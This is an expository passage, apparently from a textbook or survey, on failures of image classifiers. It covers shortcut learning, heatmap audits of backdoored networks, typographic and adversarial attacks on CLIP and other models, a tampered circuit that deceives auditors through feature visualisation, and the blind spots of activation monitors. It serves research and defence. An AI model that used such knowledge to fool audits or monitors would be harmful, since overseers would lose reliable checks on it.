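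The deep network had a different shortcut. It needed square images, so the developers' software extended photographs that weren't square by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane photographs this usually added a plain blue strip of sky, which the network learned to use to recognise aeroplanes. Changing how the software extended the photographs strongly affected the network's output.

Lapuschkin and colleagues call such classifiers "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching its trainer's reactions.

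### How training produces a shortcut

Suppose a training set has 500 photographs of horses and 500 of other things, and a tag appears on 90% of the horse photographs and 1% of the others. Then 450 horse photographs and 5 others have the tag. Labeling every tagged photograph "horse" and every untagged one "not horse" would be correct for 450 horse photographs and 495 others, an accuracy of 94.5%.

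The network can also look at the animal. Suppose it detects a horse-like shape in 80% of the horse photographs and 20% of the others, so that shape alone would give an accuracy of 80%. Training rewards the network for weighting each clue by how much it changes the odds of a horse. If the two clues are independent within each class, the best possible logit for "horse" is the sum of two terms:

$$z = \underbrace{\ln\frac{P(\text{tag clue}\mid\text{horse})}{P(\text{tag clue}\mid\text{other})}}_{+4.50\text{ with tag},\ -2.29\text{ without}} + \underbrace{\ln\frac{P(\text{shape clue}\mid\text{horse})}{P(\text{shape clue}\mid\text{other})}}_{+1.39\text{ or }-1.39}$$

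The sum is at least 3.1 for images with a tag and at most −0.9 for those without, so the network labels every tagged image "horse" and every untagged image "other". Although the network has learned something about shape, this never changes the label.

If the tag then disappears from all photographs, the network labels everything "other", including every horse. Its accuracy falls from 94.5% to 50%, but its average confidence falls only from 94.5% to about 84%. A network that used only shape would still be right 80% of the time.

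An ordinary test set gives no warning of this, because the tag is just as common there as in the training set. The problem becomes visible when the developer divides the images into groups:

| Group | Photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Horses with a tag | 450 | 100% |
| Horses without a tag | 50 | 0% |
| Other photographs with a tag | 5 | 0% |
| Other photographs without a tag | 495 | 100% |

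The network relies on the tag in this example because the tag predicts the label better than the animal's shape does. Networks also tend to rely on clues that are easy to learn, a tendency Delzer and Bender (2026) call simplicity bias in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*. A tag that always looks the same is easier to learn than an animal seen from many angles.

Delzer and Bender produced the same effect with microscope images of healthy tissue and breast cancer. The images came from two hospitals, and one hospital's images were pinker. They chose 1,000 images so that the hospital matched the diagnosis in 98% of cases, and trained a small network on 800 of them. It scored 99.0% on the remaining 200, but only 55.3% on a test set with equal numbers of images from each combination of hospital and diagnosis. Its accuracy on the worst combination was 9.2%.

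### Heatmaps, clusters and subgroups

A heatmap shows which pixels contributed most to a classifier's answer. Lapuschkin and colleagues made theirs with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the score for a label and works backwards through the layers. At each step, it divides a unit's share of the score, or relevance, among the inputs to that unit:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

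Here $R_j$ is the relevance of unit *j* and $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of input *i* to that unit. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to it, they receive 6 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevances of the pixels add up to the original score. The Fisher-vector classifier's heatmap for a tagged horse photograph was brightest in the corner with the tag.

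Nobody can inspect a heatmap for every image in a large dataset. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) sorts them into groups so that a person needs to look at only a few:

1. Make a heatmap for each image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group similar heatmaps with a method called spectral clustering.
4. Use the results of the clustering to find classes with clearly separate groups, and show these to a person.

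For the horse photographs, SpRAy found four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other features of riding events. In the last two it relied on the tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide ones in the other. SpRAy also led the researchers to the aeroplane shortcut, which they had missed when they looked through heatmaps by hand. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapts the method to larger datasets and ranks classes by how cleanly their heatmaps separate, which suggests where to look first.

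A person still has to decide which groups are a problem. A developer might accept hurdles as useful context for recognizing horses in holiday pictures, but reject them for a system that has to find loose horses on a road.

Someone who already suspects a particular detail can test it more directly by adding it to images or erasing it than by using a heatmap. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) add the detail to images that the classifier does not assign to a given class, and score the percentage that change to that class. The network in the worked example would score 100% for the tag.

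Comparing accuracy between hospitals or groups of patients requires enough images from each group, but it can be done without looking inside the network. In the tissue experiment, the 200 images held back from training included only two from each rare group, so the measured accuracy for each could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Comparing hospitals can also miss a shortcut that works at all of them. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a chest drain, which is clearly visible on an X-ray. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) explains that popular X-ray collections often include patients who already have a drain, so a network can learn to detect the drain and then do worse on patients who haven't yet been treated. Since hospitals everywhere use drains, the network could score well at every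 site. The problem appears only when someone compares its accuracy on patients with and without drains. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists other shortcuts researchers have found in medical classifiers, including the make of an MRI scanner and a surgeon's pen marks on skin.

### Testing the tools with planted faults

The horse and aeroplane cases show that heatmaps can reveal a shortcut, but they don't show how often heatmaps miss one. To measure that, researchers need networks whose faults they already know. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) tested five visualisation methods on 24 faulty versions of ResNet-50. Four produce heatmaps, and the fifth, Caricatures, generates a picture that exaggerates what a layer responds to in an image.

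They compared each faulty network with 12 normal ones that differed only in their random seed. For each image, they measured how far the faulty network's visualisation was from the normal networks' visualisations, and divided this by the average distance among the normal ones to get a score. If the first distance is 0.6 and the second is 0.4, the score is 1.5. A method counted as detecting a fault if the faulty network's average score over 50 images was higher than that of every normal network.

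Ten of the networks had undergone unusual training that in most cases clearly lowered their ordinary accuracy, and each method detected at least nine of them. The other 14 had subtler faults. In the four with a planted shortcut, the researchers had printed the number of the correct class in the corner of between 10% and 100% of the training images. Six others had hidden triggers planted on purpose. The table shows how many networks each method detected:

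| Fault | Networks | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted shortcut | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden trigger | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| One class missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred in training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients found every shortcut but only one trigger, while Caricatures did the opposite, so a method's success on one kind of fault is weak evidence that it will work on another. The methods were also inconsistent at identifying the images that a fault affected. For the printed numbers, Integrated Gradients had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.85 on three of the networks but 0.42 on the fourth, and Grad-CAM was close to chance on all four.

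Denain and Steinhardt designed these tests to be easy, so the failures are more informative than the successes. An engineer checking a new network would rarely have 12 normal copies to compare it with.

Adebayo and colleagues studied a harder case, where the person checking the network doesn't know what to look for. They planted three kinds of shortcut in classifiers of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs: a visible tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Heatmaps usually highlighted the tag when an image contained it, but they were much less reliable for the blur, which has no obvious location or outline.

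Heatmaps also highlighted the tag for networks that did not use it. For the hand X-rays, the researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a similarity score where identical images get 1. Networks that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, and networks that ignored it still scored 0.46 to 0.61. A bright patch on a heatmap is therefore a reason to erase the detail and see whether the answer changes, but it doesn't prove that the network relies on that detail.

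If the person checking heatmaps looks only at images without the tag, the heatmaps have no tag to highlight. On such images, three of the four heatmap methods produced maps for faulty networks that were only weakly similar to those for normal networks. But a practitioner would have no normal network for comparison, and the difference would not show that a tag was the cause.

In the same study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Among people who had not been warned about shortcuts, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4 without an explanation of its answers and 3 with one. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among those who had been warned, the median was still 3 for people using heatmaps but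 fell to 2 for people using a concept test, which measures how strongly a label depends on an idea that the user defines with example images.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may reveal unknown shortcuts. It adds that researchers have no agreed way to compare these methods. The evidence supports using heatmaps to investigate a suspected shortcut, but heatmaps that show no shortcuts are weak evidence that a network has none.

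### Finding and repairing shortcuts in 2025 and 2026

SpRAy is meant to find shortcuts that nobody suspects, but Delzer and Bender tested it on nine training sets with known ones. It sorted the images well enough to be useful for five of them. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers usually had to outline the groups by hand, and they already knew which shortcut to look for. In one set of portraits, the shortcut was a watermark that varied from faint to solid. Only 20% of the 30 images that SpRAy assigned to one rare group belonged there.

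These conditions were harder than in the horse case, where the copyright tag was either present or absent and appeared on a fifth of the horse photographs. In most of the new sets, each rare group made up 1% of the images. Some of the apparent failures may also have been discoveries. In one tissue set, where the researchers were looking for differences in colour, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar that covered part of the picture. They had not planned this shortcut, but by chance the bar appeared in only one class.

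*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a language model to search for shortcuts. The method breaks a chest X-ray network's activations into 12,288 simpler features and keeps the 120 that best separate images with a collapsed lung from those without. The language model scores each feature for how likely it is to be a shortcut, without any labels showing which patients have drains. In one version, the instructions mention tubes and drains. In the other, the language model is told only to judge whether the feature marks something that is not itself evidence of the disease, which is closer to searching for an unknown shortcut. This could work well for a drain, which is easy to name, but a slight difference in image compression may be harder to recognise. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) instead looks for the parts of a chest X-ray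 network that carry information about a shortcut.

Once developers know about a shortcut, they can try to remove it without training a new network from scratch. Delzer and Bender compared five methods:

- **DFR** retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of images from every group.
- **Group DRO** retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors.
- **P-ClArC** finds the direction in the activations that corresponds to the shortcut, gives every image the same value along it, and then retrains the later layers.
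- **RR-ClArC** retrains the network with a penalty for responding to that direction.
- **CFKD** alters each image until the network changes its answer. If a teacher who knows the task says that the true label is still the same, the altered image joins the training set with that label.

The table gives accuracy averaged over the groups for four of the nine training sets. For this comparison, the methods that need to know which images contain the shortcut received the correct information.

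| Task and shortcut | Before repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in tissue; hospital colour, two rare groups | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital colour, one rare group | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Smiling; watermark, two rare groups | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
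| Growth stage of ovarian follicles; size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD had the best average in six of the nine sets, but it had extra help from a teacher network, trained on balanced data, that stood in for a human expert. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers. No method was reliable on every set. On the tissue images with one rare group, CFKD and RR-ClArC brought no improvement, while the much simpler DFR did best.

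Repairs also depend on knowing which images contain the shortcut. When Delzer and Bender used SpRAy's groups instead of the correct ones, RR-ClArC's score on the follicle images fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, which is lower than before the repair.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, make a small change to the weights of one layer. They use an image that contains the misleading detail and a copy with the detail removed. If *k*\* is what the layer receives from the first image, they replace its weights *W* with

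$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}$$

The matrix *C* summarises the inputs that the layer already handles, and Λ sets the size of the change. Suppose a unit weights a horse-like shape by 2 and a tag by 3. A tagged horse has inputs (1, 1) and produces 5, while the cleaned copy has inputs (1, 0) and produces 2. If *C* is computed from these two inputs, $C^{-1}k^*$ is (0, 1), so the change affects only the tag's weight. Setting Λ to −3 reduces that weight to zero, and both images then produce 2.

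In a real network the best layer to change varies, so Yang and colleagues estimate which one would reduce the fault most. Someone must first notice the detail and remove it from an image, but they report that one cleaned image can be enough. They also tried the method on photographs of skin lesions.

In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) try to prevent the problem during training. Their method separates signs of disease from several misleading clues at once by reducing how much the network's description of one reveals about the others. They report that the network relied less on shortcuts in both MRI scans and X-rays.

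### Audits before release and accuracy by site

As long as a shortcut works, a monitor has nothing to detect, because the image is ordinary, the answer is right and the confidence is high. An alarm would count as a false positive under the error-based scoring that Guérin and colleagues recommend.

Confidence may not reveal the problem even after the shortcut fails. In the worked example, the network labels an untagged horse with a horse-like shape "other" with 71% confidence. It gives the same label and confidence to an untagged cow with a horse-like shape, so no confidence threshold can separate the two.

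An input monitor might detect that images come from a new hospital, because networks can easily tell hospitals apart. An alarm would be a reason to measure accuracy at the new site rather than to reject individual images.

The main check therefore has to happen before release. People who know how the images were made can list details that might reveal the label, such as drains, side markers, scanner types and the software's own padding, and SpRAy may help find others. Auditors can then add or erase each detail and compare accuracy with and without it. Testing at hospitals that supplied no training data can reveal the effect of a shortcut that nobody has identified, as it did for the pneumonia detector.

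After release, developers need to keep measuring accuracy separately for each site, because a new scanner or a change in treatment can make a shortcut stop working. This takes a lot of data. At a hospital where 1% of X-rays show pneumonia, doctors would have to review about 3,900 to find 39 cases. If the classifier detected 80% of those cases, the margin of error for that detection rate would be about 13 percentage points, so a moderate drop could go unnoticed for months. Reviewing extra images from patients known to have had pneumonia would give a more precise detection rate with less work, but measuring false alarms would still require X-rays from patients without it.

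## Internal features nobody designed: CLIP and vision transformers

Auditors can often guess that a classifier relies on a shortcut such as a chest drain by considering where its training images came from, but some unexpected behaviours are harder to guess. CLIP, a vision-language model, had learned to read text in images, so a handwritten word could cause it to label an object incorrectly. Large vision transformers had learned to store information in blank parts of a picture, which produced activations about ten times the usual size but barely affected classification accuracy. Both behaviours complicate monitoring based on activations.

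### Units that respond to a photograph, a drawing or a word

CLIP learns by matching pictures to their captions. Many pictures on the web contain text, and captions often repeat it, as with a poster or a book cover. A network that can read this text can match more pictures to their captions, so training rewards reading even though nobody set it as a goal.

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied what individual units in CLIP's image network respond to. One unit responds to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him, spiders and a picture of the word "spider". The researchers called such units multimodal neurons. In a sample of 50 units from the last convolutional layer, they could interpret 76%. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and they could not interpret the remaining 6%.

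"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" examines one CLIP unit in more detail, using about 650 labelled images that activated it to different degrees. More than 90% of the images that drove its activation over 30 standard deviations from zero were related to Donald Trump. The unit responded more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence.

### The apple labelled "iPod"

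If a word and a photograph activate the same unit, writing an object's name on something else could cause CLIP to classify it as that object. To test this, the researchers stuck a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it to a Granny Smith apple. CLIP had classified the bare apple correctly. With the paper attached, it classified the apple as an iPod with near certainty, according to Rohin Shah's summary in the *Alignment Newsletter*, and Gizmodo reported that its confidence was higher than it had been for the correct label. CLIP also classified a photograph of a meerkat with "iPod" printed across it eight times, giving "iPod" 95.5% confidence and "meerkat" 0.2%.

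Goh and colleagues then printed words on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The classifier had labelled 74.2% of these photographs correctly without the words. The table shows how often adding the words changed its answer to the intended label.

| Added text | Intended label | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
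| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

Neither "meow" nor the dollar signs name the label they produced. The researchers found these triggers by looking for units that respond both to an object and to related text, so they had predicted particular errors by studying the inside of the network.

The size of writing in an image affects how much it misleads CLIP. Noever and Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, got CLIP to label an apple as a bee with over 98% confidence by adding the word "bee". The word "bike" in small letters on a photograph of a Model T car lowered CLIP's confidence without changing its answer, but larger lettering did change it.

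Shah objects to the conclusion that CLIP mistakes the apple for an iPod. The picture contains both an apple and the word "iPod", and the classifier has to choose one label. Suppose there are only two labels, and the bare apple gives "Granny Smith" a logit of 4 and "iPod" a logit of 0. The confidence in "Granny Smith" is then 0.982. If adding the word raises only the "iPod" logit, to 10, the confidence in "iPod" becomes 0.998. The "Granny Smith" logit is still 4, so the evidence for an apple is as strong as before, but the confidences after softmax don't show this.

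Shah later reported that better-worded descriptions greatly reduced these errors, which suggests that CLIP's internal representation of the image distinguishes the apple from the paper. This remedy works only if the user expects writing in the picture. It also can't be used with the classifier in the table, which used a trained last layer with fixed labels instead of written descriptions. A monitor still needs to detect the wrong label, whether or not the network also contains the right one.

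### Written words and newer models

Newer models still make this mistake. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites results from SCAM, a large set of real photographs of objects with a misleading word placed next to them. The words lowered accuracy by 26% on average across 99 vision-language models. The same study describes the weakness as persisting across model sizes, so choosing a larger model may not remove it.

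The weakness also affects systems that answer questions about pictures, because many of them use CLIP to process the image. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that suppressing the parts of CLIP that represent written words substantially improved several such systems' answers about pictures containing misleading text.

CLIP's ability to read text in images is often useful, so it is hard to decide how much of it to remove. Shah describes an experiment in which Stanislav Fort added a sticker with the correct class name to each CIFAR-10 test photograph, and CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. A classifier of supermarket products probably should use the text on the packet, but one that sorts fruit should ignore a sticker.

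### Patches, tokens and abnormally large activations

A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches. A 224-by-224-pixel image cut into patches 14 pixels wide gives 16 rows of 16, or 256 patches. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and adds one more, the class token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the image. In every layer, a step called attention passes information between tokens, and a second step processes each token separately. By the last layer, the class token holds a summary of the whole image, which the classifier uses to choose a label.

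A token's size is its norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. For example, the token (3, 4) has a norm of 5.

The odd behaviour came to light when LOST, a program that locates objects without labels, worked well with a vision transformer called DINO but badly with its more capable successor, DINOv2. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) compared the two models and found bright specks in DINOv2's attention maps, which show how much the class token takes from each patch. The specks were patch tokens with norms roughly ten times as large as the rest. Most of DINOv2's patch tokens had norms between 0 and 100, but 2.37% were above 150.

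Outliers mostly appear in plain areas such as a uniform background, where a patch looks almost the same as its neighbours. To find out what the tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on single tokens. From an ordinary token, the classifier could tell the patch's position 41.7% of the time, but from an outlier only 22.8%. Outliers were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels. But they were much better for identifying what the whole picture showed, especially when the classes were finely divided:

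| Task | One ordinary token | One outlier token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Aircraft types | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Bird species | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% |
| Car models | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

The token for a patch of empty sky can reveal the type of aircraft elsewhere in the picture. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the network learns to recognize patches that carry little information and reuses their tokens to store and process information about the whole image.

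Whether outliers appear depends on the model's size and training. Among six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had them. In the largest, which has 40 layers, they emerged around layer 15, and only after a third of training. OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DeiT-III (a transformer trained on labelled images) had outliers at a smaller size too, so size alone doesn't explain them. Darcet and colleagues could not fully determine which aspects of training cause them.

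The threshold for an outlier is also unclear. Darcet and colleagues chose the cutoff of 150 by eye for DINOv2 and warned that it varies between models. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead counts the largest 2% of tokens in each model as outliers. This makes models with different scales easier to compare, but it means every model has outliers by definition, even one whose largest tokens are not unusually large.

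### Giving the network somewhere else to store information

If the network uses patches for storage, it should stop when it has a better place to store information. Darcet and colleagues tested this by adding extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no part of the image. The network can write to them during processing and discards them at the end. When they trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III from scratch with registers, the outliers disappeared from the patches. One register was enough to remove them from DINOv2's attention maps, though they used four in most experiments. This is good evidence for the storage explanation, because a numerical fault would not be expected to move into an empty token.

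Training a large model again is expensive. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a way to add a register to a finished model. They first traced the outliers in OpenCLIP to the sixth layer, where fewer than ten units had consistently high activations at the affected patches. Their method has four steps:

1. Run a set of images through the model and mark the patches whose norms exceed a threshold.
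2. For each unit in the layers up to the point where outliers appear, average its activation over the marked patches.
3. Keep the units with the highest averages, ten in the case of OpenCLIP.
4. Add an empty token. For each of these units, copy its highest activation to the new token and set its activation to zero everywhere else.

The outlier then forms in the new token. The researchers could also move outliers to any patch, and even arrange them in the shape of a heart. Changing randomly chosen units instead had little effect, so these few units control where outliers appear.

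The table compares three versions of DINOv2. The last column shows how often LOST located an object correctly in a standard set of photographs.

| Version | ImageNet accuracy | Objects located |
|---|---|---|
| No registers | 86.3% | 32.2% |
| Trained with registers | 86.7% | 56.2% |
| Register added afterwards | 86.3% | 53.8% |

ImageNet accuracy hardly differs between models with and without registers, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Adding registers makes some models better at locating objects, but it changed OpenCLIP's result by only 0.1 percentage points.

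Jiang and colleagues also used outliers to defend CLIP against misleading words. A patch that becomes an outlier loses most of its local information, so moving outliers onto the writing should erase the information about the words. They tested this on about 1,000 photographs of objects with a wrong name written on top, using text-recognition software to find the words. CLIP gave the written name for 50.5% of the photographs before the change and 7.5% after it. Painting over the writing with its average colour worked about as well (7.6%), so the experiment is more useful as evidence about the mechanism than as a defence.

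### How far to trust a picture of what a unit detects

Goh and colleagues used feature visualisation, among other tools, to interpret CLIP's units. It starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase one unit's activation. If the result is full of feathers, the researcher concludes that the unit detects feathers. The evolutionary search that fooled AlexNet also looked for images that maximise an output, and many of the images it found were unrecognisable, which is a reason to be cautious about explanations based on this kind of search.

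Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a feature visualisation can be completely misleading. They built a small circuit around two existing units, *F*, which responds to feathers, and *D*, which responds to doughnuts. A detector *E* outputs 1 for natural photographs and 0 for synthetic images. In simplified form, with a large constant *k*, the new unit computes

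$$A = \text{ReLU}(D - kE) + \text{ReLU}(F - k(1-E))$$

Suppose the doughnut unit's output *D* is 3, the feather unit's output *F* is 5, and *k* is 100. For a photograph, the first term is zero and *A* equals *F*, which is 5. For a synthetic image, the second term is zero and *A* equals *D*, which is 3. Feature visualisation uses synthetic images, so it shows a doughnut, although the unit behaves like the feather unit on every real photograph. When the researchers replaced all the visualisations in the last layer of Inception-V1, an older ImageNet classifier, its accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

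Such a circuit requires someone to tamper with the network, for example a company that wants to mislead an outside auditor. To see whether the problem arises without tampering, Geirhos and colleagues compared how an ordinary Inception-V1 processes photographs of a class and the visualisation for that class. They scaled the similarity of activations so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The visualisations scored close to 0 in the first two-thirds of the layers, and similarity rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a visualisation for "cat" produced activations about as different from those for a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza did.

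Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on any method based on finding the images with the highest and lowest activation. Two units can share the same highest and lowest points and differ everywhere else. If activations run from 0 to 1, one unit might give 0.1 for a particular photograph and another 0.9, even though their visualisations are identical. Someone who sees only the extremes can guarantee an error of at most 0.5 by always guessing 0.5, and no other rule gives a better guarantee for neural networks in general. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that visualisations are usually wrong. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to form ideas and then confirming those ideas with other methods.

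### Methods that test what a feature does

The findings about CLIP survive the criticism because other ways of studying a network don't rely on synthetic images. Goh and colleagues also examined real photographs and pictures of words, and they tested their interpretation directly with the labelled apple. Shah mentions a more demanding test on an image classifier, in which a researcher set the weights of a curve-detecting circuit of about 50,000 parameters by hand, without looking at the original, and got a working detector.

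Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, searched for classifier faults using natural images. They generated synthetic patches that changed a classifier's prediction, then searched 265,457 natural images for ones that produced similar activations. Finally, they pasted the best candidates into photographs to see whether the prediction changed. Adding a cat to a picture of an envelope, for example, tends to make the classifier label it a carton. Of 5,000 natural patches chosen for pairs of easily confused classes, 963 worked at least half the time. For unrelated classes, such as clothing and traffic objects, only one patch in 1,000 did. Because the final test uses natural images, a misleading synthetic patch would waste effort but not produce a false finding.

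More recent work breaks activations into simpler features, as the language-model search for shortcuts in chest X-rays did. Researchers call these features sparse because only a few are active for any one image. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a related approach to find the attention heads that carry information about written words in CLIP. A head is one of several attention steps that run in parallel in a layer. Intervening on those heads improved classification of photographs with misleading words by up to 46.9% and reduced accuracy on general images by at most 1%. *Dyslexify* (2025) had also located and suppressed the components responsible for errors caused by misleading words, without retraining the model.

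Suppressing a component and measuring the change gives stronger evidence than a picture of what the component prefers, because it uses real images and tests cause and effect. The 46.9% figure is the best result across five versions of CLIP and four test sets, so a typical gain is smaller. Because the researchers knew they were looking for written words, the result is better evidence that these methods can locate and repair a known fault than that they would reveal an unknown one. Geirhos and colleagues add that people can manipulate a network so that its most activating natural images also mislead, so an auditor who doesn't trust the developer needs more than one kind of evidence.

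### Consequences for monitors that read activations

An extreme activation can be part of a network's normal operation. For example, one CLIP unit routinely exceeds 30 standard deviations for pictures of Donald Trump. A monitor built on the assumption that the unit's activations follow a bell curve would raise an alarm at every such picture, because a value that high would essentially never occur in a bell curve.

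Outlier tokens cause a similar problem in vision transformers. Of 256 patches, about six are outliers. If the other 250 have a norm of 50 and the six have a norm of 500, the six account for about 70% of the sum of squared norms, so a monitor that computes distance over all the patches would mostly be measuring a few pieces of background. A monitor that learned one range for all patches would also have to accept norms of 500 everywhere, so it would miss an ordinary patch whose norm had risen to 300. Separate ranges for outliers and other patches would help, as would a register, but monitoring only the class token is a simpler way to avoid the problem.

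Cutting off the extreme values is a poor solution. When Jiang and colleagues set the responsible units in OpenCLIP to zero without providing a register, ImageNet accuracy dropped by about 20%. Adding a register is safer and keeps accuracy the same, but it changes the activations, so an engineer who adds one has to set up the monitor again.

The opposite mistake is to treat normal activations as safe. The word "iPod" on an apple activates units that a real iPod also activates, so their values can stay within the range the monitor recorded in training. A monitor that checks combinations of activations might detect signs of both an apple and an iPod, but many ordinary photographs also show two objects. Harmful associations can also produce normal activations. Goh and colleagues found a unit in CLIP that responds to pictures of the words "terrorism" and "attack" and also to "Islam" and "Muslim".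 The network learned this association in training, so a typical activation does not show that the unit is harmless.

For written words, a check on the input is more promising. The system can find any writing, paint over it, classify the image again and raise an alarm if the label changes. Judging by Jiang and colleagues' test, this check would have caught at least 85% of the successful attacks. But it would also raise false alarms on book covers, packaging and other objects that the classifier correctly recognises by their writing, and it would miss any word that the text-recognition software failed to find.

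## Small deliberate changes that alter the label

A classifier can give a different label after an image is changed too slightly for people to notice. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made tiny changes to photographs that AlexNet had labelled correctly. AlexNet then labelled all the examples they published, including a school bus, as ostriches. The typical change to a pixel value was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), or less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. Szegedy and colleagues called the altered images adversarial examples. Unlike a planted trigger, an adversarial example requires no access to the training data.

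"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports finding an adversarial example for every image tried, on every network studied. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. A classifier still labelled 51% of handwritten digits correctly when random noise made them almost unreadable, but deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

Some altered images also fooled networks other than the one used to make them. Digits altered to fool one network fooled a smaller one 20.3% of the time. Random noise about one and a half times as strong as the alterations never fooled the smaller network, and noise more than four times as strong fooled it only 5% of the time. Altered digits could also fool a network trained on an entirely separate set of digits. An attacker may therefore be able to use one network to make an image that fools another whose inner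 workings are secret.

### Many tiny changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the toy classifier with four pixels, which computes a weighted sum. An early guess had been nearly the opposite, that the networks are so irregular that wrong answers lie in small pockets close to every image.

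Suppose someone changes each of *n* inputs by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every change then pushes the score the same way. If the average size of a weight is *m*, the score shifts by

$$\epsilon \times m \times n$$

A colour image 224 pixels wide and high has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. Suppose the score is the lead of "dog" over "cat", and the weights have an average size of 0.01. Changing every input by 1/255, or one brightness step, in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by about 5.9. If the score starts at 3, the confidence in "dog" falls from 95% to 5%.

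Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights have size 0.01, the typical shift is ε × *m* × √*n*, or about 0.015, which is 388 times smaller than the shift from a deliberate change. This explains why a network can tolerate heavy noise and still fail on a much weaker deliberate change.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed that small deliberate changes can make even a purely linear classifier mislabel images. Their classifier for separating handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary digits. The rate rose to 99% when they changed each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, which still leaves the digits readable to people.

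Deep networks are less linear than this account assumes, because a ReLU network applies different linear functions in different regions of the input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found many such regions between an image and its altered version, and they tended to be more densely packed than those along random directions. The formula is therefore only a rough guide to a real network, though many small effects can still add up when the linear function changes between regions.

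The formula also suggests that images with more inputs are easier to attack, and mathematicians have asked whether having many inputs makes adversarial examples unavoidable. The answer depends on how the images are distributed. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes proofs that even a perfect classifier has adversarial examples if each class is spread thinly enough over the space of possible inputs, and that they are avoidable if each class occupies a small enough part of that space. Real photographs are probably closer to the second case, since almost every random grid of pixels looks like static, but nobody has shown that they are concentrated enough.

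### Patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see

The linear account explains how small changes can have a large effect, but not why a network would give weight to such faint details. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose that the details are useful. Photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label, and training reinforces the use of any pattern that does.

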